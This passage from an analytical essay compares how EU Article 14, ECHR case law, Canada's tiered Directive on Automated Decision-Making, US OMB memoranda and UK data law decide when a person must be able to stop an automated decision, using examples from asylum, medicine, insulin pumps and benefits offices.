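European human rights law already requires some delays of this kind. Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees an effective remedy. The European Court of Human Rights, which applies the Convention and is not an EU court, has had to decide whether a challenge to a deportation can be effective if the state may deport the person before a judge rules.

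In *Čonka v. Belgium* (2002), Belgium had deported a Roma family to Slovakia. They could have asked a court for an urgent suspension, but a request did not automatically stop the removal. The government replied that in practice the authorities waited for the court's answer, but the European Court of Human Rights held that people need a guarantee rather than a practical arrangement. A remedy must be able to prevent measures that violate the Convention and have potentially irreversible effects.

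In *Gebremedhin v. France* (2007), France had refused entry to an Eritrean journalist who sought asylum at a Paris airport. The Court held that where someone faces a real risk of torture or similar treatment, the remedy must automatically suspend the removal.

The Court does not require automatic suspension in every removal case. In *De Souza Ribeiro v. France* (2012), it did not require it for a Brazilian man who relied on his right to family life. It still found a violation, because France removed him from French Guiana less than an hour after he applied to a court, which had no chance to examine his case. That court later found the removal order unlawful. In *Khlaifia v. Italy* (2016), the Court confirmed that a complaint about collective expulsion does not require automatic suspension if the person claims no risk of death or ill-treatment.

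None of these judgments concerned AI. They apply directly to a removal whether or not software helped to assess the asylum claim, because the Convention binds the state. Using them to interpret Article 14, or applying them to other kinds of output, is only an analogy. The judgments also dealt with challenges brought by the affected person, whereas Article 14 concerns people who oversee the system for the organisation.

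The analogy still supports an automatic hold when a wrong output could lead to death or torture, and a real opportunity to intervene when the possible harm is less extreme. This is close to what "appropriate and proportionate" suggests. *Čonka* also shows why a habit of waiting is a weak safeguard. If an asylum office normally waits for a caseworker before acting on a system's rating, staff could drop the habit in a busy week. Software that can't release the rating until the caseworker has read the file is closer to a guarantee.

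### When waiting does the harm

Delaying a decision or requiring approval for it works only if little goes wrong while the system waits, which is often not the case in medicine. Annex III covers systems that prioritise emergency calls or patients who need emergency care, so Article 14 will apply to some systems in which a few minutes' delay can be fatal.

In their example of software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, Gaube and colleagues list delayed diagnosis as a risk alongside missed findings and unnecessary treatment. Suppose the software raises 100 alerts, 20 of them for patients who have a bleed. If a senior radiologist must approve each alert before it reaches the emergency team, and this takes 30 minutes on average, those 20 patients wait a total of 10 hours. If the radiologist rejects all 80 false alerts, and each would have taken the team five minutes to check, approval saves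 the team less than seven hours. An hour's delay for a patient with a bleed can do far more harm than the loss of an hour of the team's time.

The hospital doesn't have to choose between a fast system and a human decision. It can send the alert at once and have a doctor decide on treatment. A mistaken alert is mostly reversible, because the team can look at the scan and return to other work, while an operation is not. (Too many false alerts would still teach the team to ignore them, so the hospital should track how many are wrong.)

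The choice is harder when the urgent step is the treatment. Without CPR, a person's chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by about 7–10% for every minute before a shock. Some defibrillators therefore analyse the heart rhythm and deliver the shock without anyone pressing a button. A wrong shock can do harm, but waiting for a doctor to approve a necessary one would usually be worse. If such a device used AI and the Act classed it as high-risk, requiring prior approval would probably be inappropriate because it would increase the danger that Article 14 aims to reduce.

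Automatic systems can also fail by doing nothing. The EDPS cites Babylon Health's symptom checker, which the UK's health regulator criticised in 2018 because it had missed signs of serious conditions such as heart attacks. Having a person approve every alert would not have caught these mistakes, because the system raised no alert. Patients need a way to reach a person even when the system detects no emergency.

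### Strict limits for the insulin pump

With an automatic insulin pump, it is impractical for a person to approve every dose and a long delay can be harmful, so the remaining option is to set limits in advance. The EDPS wants systems to have guardrails that halt or change their actions in conditions they can't handle.

How strict the limit should be depends on what happens if the sensor is wrong. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers the patient's blood sugar by 3 mmol/L (the usual unit in Europe), the target is 6, and anything below 4 is too low. The sensor reads 15, but the true value is 6. The pump calculates a correction of

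*(15 − 6) ÷ 3 = 3 units*

which would be enough to lower the patient's blood sugar by 9 and could kill her. To keep her at 4 or above whatever the sensor reads, the pump may deliver no more than

*(6 − 4) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.67 units*

The doctor might therefore limit automatic correction to 0.5 units over several hours, which would lower her glucose to 4.5. These simplified figures ignore food, exercise and the insulin she needs anyway, so they are no guide to dosing. The limit assumes that she starts at 6. If her true value were 4.5, even half a unit would take her to 3, so the doctor has to plan for the lowest value that is reasonably likely.

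If the reading of 15 is correct, the limit leaves her blood sugar high, because half a unit only brings it down to 13.5. But moderately high blood sugar usually causes harm much more slowly than an insulin overdose, as long as she still receives her basic insulin. That gives the pump time to wake her and prompt her to do a finger-prick test with a separate meter. If the meter also shows about 15, she can approve a larger dose based on an independent reading, which the patient in AESIA's example lacked.

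In this arrangement, the limit protects her while she sleeps, the finger-prick gives her evidence on which to base her approval, and her doctor can check the records and adjust the limit. It could still fail if the alarm wakes her so often that she starts to ignore it. The arrangement would have a good chance of satisfying Article 14 under the combined-measures reading, but it might not under a strict before-effect reading, because nobody could stop the small automatic doses.

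*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that oversight that exists only before an agent starts its work, such as an initial consent screen, does not give people the means to intervene that Article 14 requires. That is a good argument against treating the doctor's prescription as sufficient oversight. It is weaker against a limit that the pump applies to every dose, when a person can stop the pump and a doctor revises the limit. The paper also describes the opposite danger, that a request for approval arrives only after an irreversible step, and regards the right number of requests as an open research question.

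EU medical device law may eventually settle the question for pumps. It already requires devices that deliver substances to prevent dangerous amounts as far as possible, which is a rule about limits rather than human approval. The Omnibus exception for products with equivalent protection, Article 2(13) in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, could limit how Article 14 applies to pumps. The Commission has also proposed making the device rules the primary framework for medical devices. In *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), Taylor Wessing expects that reform to be the main setting for debate about how the two sets of rules fit together. If either change reduced the role of Article 14, pump makers would still need limits, but the Act might no longer determine what a person must be able to do.

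### Not using the system

Sometimes none of these measures is good enough. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* states that when there is too little time for a person to review an action, an organisation can either automate it without approval of each action or not automate it. The paper is about software security, but a hospital or an asylum office can face the same choice.

Article 14 doesn't expressly require anyone to abandon a system, but its structure suggests that this can be the result. The words "appropriate and proportionate" qualify the list of powers in paragraph 4, but they don't appear in paragraph 1, which requires that people can effectively oversee the system. A pump maker may therefore argue that human approval of each dose would be disproportionate, but not that effective oversight would be. If no combination of measures makes the remaining risk acceptable, Articles 9 and 14 together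 appear to bar the provider from selling the system for that use, though no court has confirmed this reading.

It is hard to prove that oversight is effective. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and that an organisation can always defend its choice afterwards as the best one possible. A checklist might confirm that a pump has a stop button and that the patient has been trained, but not whether she wakes up, does the finger-prick test and rejects a wrong dose. Langer and colleagues describe trials that measure such things, but acknowledge that the trials are expensive and their results may not carry over to other settings. The expense is easier to justify where the effect is irreversible, because the alternative is to learn from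 patients who have already been harmed.

A manufacturer that could not make automatic corrections safe, given their fast and irreversible effect, may only need to give up that function. It could sell a pump whose only automatic action is to pause insulin when blood sugar is falling. A mistaken pause raises blood sugar gradually, so the patient usually has time to make up for it with a later dose.

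## How do Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom decide when a person must have the final say?

Article 14 leaves providers, and eventually courts, to work out which outputs a person must be able to stop before they take effect. Canada's federal government scores each system and requires a person to make the final decision above a certain score. The United States tells its federal agencies to provide "suitable" oversight, and the United Kingdom has moved towards letting organisations make automated decisions as long as people can have them reviewed afterwards. The Canadian and US rules are instructions to government bodies, while the UK law also binds companies.

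### Canada's four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has applied to federal departments since April 2019. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers about 97 institutions and any system that makes or supports a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It still applies when an officer makes the final decision, so it covers software that only recommends refusing a benefit.

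The directive also covers simple rule-based software if it replaces human judgement, but not software that only performs a calculation or applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age. Unlike the AI Act, it would probably have covered Robodebt's averaging rule, which replaced an official's judgement about what someone had earned in a particular fortnight.

The directive also has large gaps. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt unless a department significantly modifies them, and the Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its own legislation. That agency pays child benefits as well as collecting tax, so a scandal like the Dutch one could happen in Canada without the directive applying.

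The directive assigns each system to one of four levels. The table gives the requirements in the version of April 2023.

| Level | Typical impact | Who may make the final decision? | Who must approve the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system | No special approval |
| II | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | The system | No special approval |
| III | High; difficult to reverse and ongoing | Only a person | The head of the department |
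| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | Only a person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At Levels III and IV, the process must also include specific points at which a person can intervene before the final decision.

Canada amended the directive in June 2025. The consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the boundary between Levels II and III but proposed more human involvement at all four levels. At Levels I and II, people would take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system's decisions. At Levels III and IV, they would have to review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness. Departments would also record overrides and complaints and use them to correct problems.

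### How answers become a level

A department finds a system's level by completing a questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk. Each answer adds points, up to a total of 169.

| Subject of the questions | Maximum points | Share of the total (rounded) |
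|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 13% |
| System | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9% |
| Type of decision | 8 | 5% |
| Impact on people and the environment | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 55 | 33% |

A score of up to 25% of the maximum gives Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV. A person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, which start at 51%, or about 86 points.

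The descriptions of the levels emphasize reversibility and duration, but these have little effect on the score. A system that scores the maximum for its impact and for the type of decision, and nothing elsewhere, has 60 points, or 36%, which is Level II. Even if its decisions are grave and irreversible, it reaches Level III only with another 26 points for things like its data sources or its algorithm. Most real systems would collect some of these points, but how much data a system uses is a poor guide to whether anyone can undo its decisions.

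### One assessment, from answers to level

A published example concerns Employment Insurance, Canada's benefit for people who lose their jobs. When new information arrives about a claim, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit. The department had received about 300,000 such cases a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. It planned to use a machine-learning model to predict whether each recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It could then close the files for which the model predicted no change and let officers concentrate on the rest.

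Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give the points for every answer.

| Subject | Points | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 2 | Without the system, service would be slow or inefficient |
| Algorithm | 0 | It is neither secret nor hard to explain |
| Type of decision | 1 | It concerns social assistance |
| Impact | 9 | Partial automation (2), reversible (1), brief (1), and little or no impact on each of five interests (5) |
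| Data | 18 | Personal information (4), several data sources (4), links to other IT systems (4), and smaller items (6) |
| **Total** | **30** | |

The department appears to have used an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had a maximum of 126 points. The system's 30 points were 24% of that maximum, so it was at Level I and could decide without direct human involvement.

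Even if the department had scored the maximum of 42 in the impact section, with everything else the same, the total would have been 63, exactly 50%. The system would still have been at Level II, where no person has to make the final decision.

Some of the answers are also questionable. The department said its clients were not particularly vulnerable, although they had lost their jobs. To explain why the effects would be reversible and brief, it said that the model would reduce the backlog and free officers for more important cases. Those are reasons to want the system, but they have nothing to do with whether anyone can undo a mistake.

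The department acknowledged that the worst case would be closing the file of someone entitled to a higher benefit. It reported that the model identified claims with no change correctly 90% of the time. If this means that one in ten of the files it closes should have stayed open, 10,000 of every 100,000 closures would be mistakes. Some of the people affected would be underpaid, and few would complain, because their payments would not have changed.

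Level I may still be the right result, but the safeguards are a better reason than the 30 points to let the system close files. An officer can correct an underpayment later. The department also planned random manual checks of files with no expected change, which could reveal how often the model was wrong, and promised a recalculation to anyone who asked about their file.

### Who checks the score?

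The department that wants the system also answers the questions, which gives it a reason to choose low-scoring answers. The tool's instructions make this easier, because departments are to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. A department that has never studied whether its decisions are reversible could therefore score lower than one that has found they aren't.

Good safeguards can lower the score too. The tool has 41 further questions about measures such as consultation, audit trails, privacy and ways to challenge a decision, worth up to 77 points. If a department earns at least 80% of these points, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score.

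Suppose the benefits office's aid system has a risk score of 95, or 56%, which is Level III, so a caseworker must make every final decision. The office then improves its records, consults more widely and sets up a complaints process, and earns 62 of the 77 points. The system's score falls to about 81, or 48%, and it may refuse people by itself. These improvements have some value, but none of them stops a wrong refusal before the letter goes out.

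Canada has some protection against careless or self-serving answers. Departments must publish the results, so a charity or journalist can compare the answers with what the system does. From Level II upwards, departments must also have outside experts review the system or publish its specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. Level I systems are exempt from this requirement, so a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I may avoid the review most likely to find the mistake.

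The official reviews identify some of these problems. *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, lists peer review, periodic review and the timing of published assessments among the directive's challenges. The 2024 draft proposed that a senior official approve each assessment and that the Secretariat monitor how departments apply the directive.

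The tool also keeps changing. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a non-profit research group, studied its development and reported that the responsible team calls it a work in progress. The maximum score has since risen from 126 to 169, but the impact section's share of it has fallen slightly, from 33% to 31%, so the change has not given serious harm more weight.

### The United States: from M-24-10 to M-25-21

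The US government has no comparable score. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has instructed federal agencies on their own use of AI in two memoranda. The first was *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21.

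| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI |
| Deadline for the minimum practices | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 3 April 2026 |
| Human oversight | Agencies identify decisions that the AI may not take without additional oversight | Agencies ensure oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
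| Fail-safe | Required where a person cannot practicably intervene at once | Required where practicable and consistent with existing agency practices |
| Challenge by the affected person | Human consideration and a possible remedy, and an opt-out where practicable, for rights-impacting AI | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |

Neither M-24-10 nor M-25-21 generally requires a person to make the final decision. M-24-10 came closer, because agencies had to consider which decisions the AI could not make alone. M-25-21 lets agencies judge what oversight is suitable without first listing those decisions.

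Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasises how much carried over from the earlier policy. Both memoranda include testing, impact assessments and waivers, but there is less continuity on the final say. The fail-safe rule also became weaker. In 2024, agencies needed a fail-safe when a person could not step in, which is when it matters most. Now they can omit one if it is impracticable or doesn't fit their existing practices.

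AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used to decide applications for critical federal benefits, check continued eligibility or detect benefit fraud. AI can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

The words "principal basis" could still leave some systems uncovered. An agency might argue that its caseworkers rely mainly on the file and use the system's rating only as background, much as the credit agency in *SCHUFA* argued that it had only supplied a number.

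An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risks to rights or safety, or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and reconfirm it every year, and the agency must publish a summary where the law and government policy allow. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the officer approves them, so a person in one might receive a real refusal from a system that has not gone through all the usual checks.

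If a high-impact use of AI doesn't comply with M-25-21, the agency must safely stop using the AI. But the memorandum creates no rights for the public. If an agency refuses an application and nobody reviews the refusal, the applicant can't sue merely because the agency ignored the memorandum, though she may have rights under other laws.

M-25-21 is clearer than Article 14 about urgent decisions. OMB explains in a footnote that a person cannot practicably approve the action of an automatic safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm. The agency using the mechanism must still decide what oversight and accountability are appropriate. An automatic defibrillator in a federal hospital could therefore deliver a shock without approval, but the hospital would need some other way to detect and correct the defibrillator's errors.

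### The United Kingdom: from prohibition to safeguards

After leaving the EU, the UK kept a version of the GDPR, including Article 22's restriction on solely automated decisions and its exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 reverses that starting point for most data. An organisation may generally take significant decisions automatically, but it must give the affected person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A lender that wanted to refuse loans automatically previously had to show that one of the three exceptions applied. It can now usually send the refusal first and have a person review it if the applicant objects.

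The change is smaller for a public benefits office, because a law could already authorise it to decide automatically.

Some decisions remain restricted:

- If a decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnic origin or religion, the organisation needs explicit consent. Otherwise, the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and there must also be a substantial public interest.
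- An organisation can't take solely automated significant decisions if it processes the data under "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground for purposes such as preventing crime.
- The police have separate rules, which also restrict automated decisions based on sensitive data.

The restriction therefore depends mainly on the kind of data, rather than on whether anyone can reverse the effect. An automatic refusal based on income could be allowed even if it cost someone her home, while a less harmful refusal that uses a medical diagnosis could be forbidden. Sensitive data deserves protection because it can easily lead to discrimination, but restricting its use does not protect people from every irreversible decision.

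In *What are the ADM safeguards?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes "human involvement" from "human intervention". Human involvement is the part a person plays while the organisation makes the decision. Human intervention is the review that someone can request after a solely automated decision, and the reviewer must be able to change the result.

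The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of an employer whose AI tool ranks job applicants by their interview answers. A recruiter reviews every score, profile and answer, can also consult CVs, and then decides whom to reject. The ICO considers this involvement meaningful, so the rules on automated decisions don't apply. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment professionals in which 37% said they had automated rejections entirely. Employers that do this would have to offer the safeguards those rules require.

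A UK employer that adds a person to the process may no longer have to offer the four safeguards, so it could be tempted to have someone glance at each rejection and call that involvement. The other three regimes largely avoid this incentive. In Canada, the directive still applies when an officer makes the decision, and a system can remain high-risk in the EU or high-impact in the United States even when a person is involved.

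The law tries to prevent this by requiring the involvement to be meaningful. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI (London's innovation office for local government) and the law firm Shoosmiths, explains that human review must be timely, competent and meaningful, not a token gesture. It adds that people often have rights to review and transparency under other rules even when the automated-decision rules don't apply.

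The details may still change. The ICO published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. Those regulations could clarify the standard without a new Act of Parliament, but they could also make it easier to meet.

### The aid system under all four regimes

Suppose the aid system mistakes an applicant's overtime for usual income, as in the earlier example, and sends a refusal that nobody has read. Assume also that the office is a public authority covered by each set of rules in turn.

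| | May the refusal go out unread? | What can happen afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Under the GDPR, generally only if a law authorises it with safeguards; Article 14 would separately require effective oversight | A person can reverse it, and the applicant can use her explanation and complaint rights |
| Canada | Yes at Levels I and II, no at Levels III and IV | She learns how to challenge it and, from Level II, receives an explanation of her own refusal |
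| United States | M-25-21 does not forbid it, but the agency must provide suitable oversight | She gets timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| United Kingdom | Generally yes, if the system uses no sensitive data | She can make her case, have a person review the refusal and contest it |

If the system also uses the applicant's disability records, the UK office needs a stronger legal basis before it can refuse her automatically. Stricter rules also apply under EU data protection law. In Canada, the records may add a few points to the system's impact score without changing its impact level. In the United States, the system was already presumed to be high-impact without them.

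If the refusal would instead cause her to lose her home immediately, the differences are almost reversed. Under Article 14, the office and the provider would need stronger protection before the refusal takes effect. In the United States, the agency would have good reason to treat earlier intervention as the only suitable oversight. In Canada, the answers about reversibility and economic impact would change, but a caseworker would have to make the decision only if the total reached 51%. The UK's rules on automated decisions would not require anyone to intervene earlier, although other public law might.

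### Fixed levels or an open standard?

The main advantage of Canada's levels is that an office can find out early whether it needs caseworkers. If its aid system proposes 200 refusals a day and each takes 20 minutes to review, Level III requires almost 67 hours of work a day. The office can budget for that work or decide not to build the system. Under Article 14, a provider might design software that sends refusals automatically and learn only years later that a court expected someone to be able to block them.

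A published score also gives outsiders something specific to challenge. Anyone can read the Employment Insurance assessment and object to the answer on vulnerable clients. It is harder to challenge an EU provider's conclusion, in technical documents the public may never see, that its oversight is "appropriate and proportionate".

But a fixed boundary makes small differences too important. With a score of 84, the aid system could refuse everyone automatically, while with 86 it could not refuse anyone automatically. An office just above the boundary would have a strong incentive to revise its answers to lower the score by two points. The experiments on prior approval suggest that a required final decision by a person can also become a formality.

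The levels apply to a whole system, although its outputs can have very different effects. At Level III, a caseworker must make the final decision even when the system recommends granting aid to an obviously eligible person. Article 14 allows a more sensible division of work, in which clear grants go out immediately and caseworkers concentrate on the refusals.

A fixed requirement for human approval would be even worse for systems that have to act immediately. For example, a rule modelled on Level IV would require someone to approve every insulin dose. Canada mostly avoids this problem because its directive covers administrative decisions rather than medical devices, but the EU would face it if it copied the levels into Article 14.

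For administrative decisions, though, the EU could achieve the same predictability without copying the score. A standard or guideline could set a default that a person must confirm any decision with serious, irreversible effects, unless waiting would be more dangerous. Points for good records or a complaints process could not cancel that requirement. The provider would still have to judge whether an effect is reversible, but it would have to defend that answer on its own rather than as one of 65 that make up a score.
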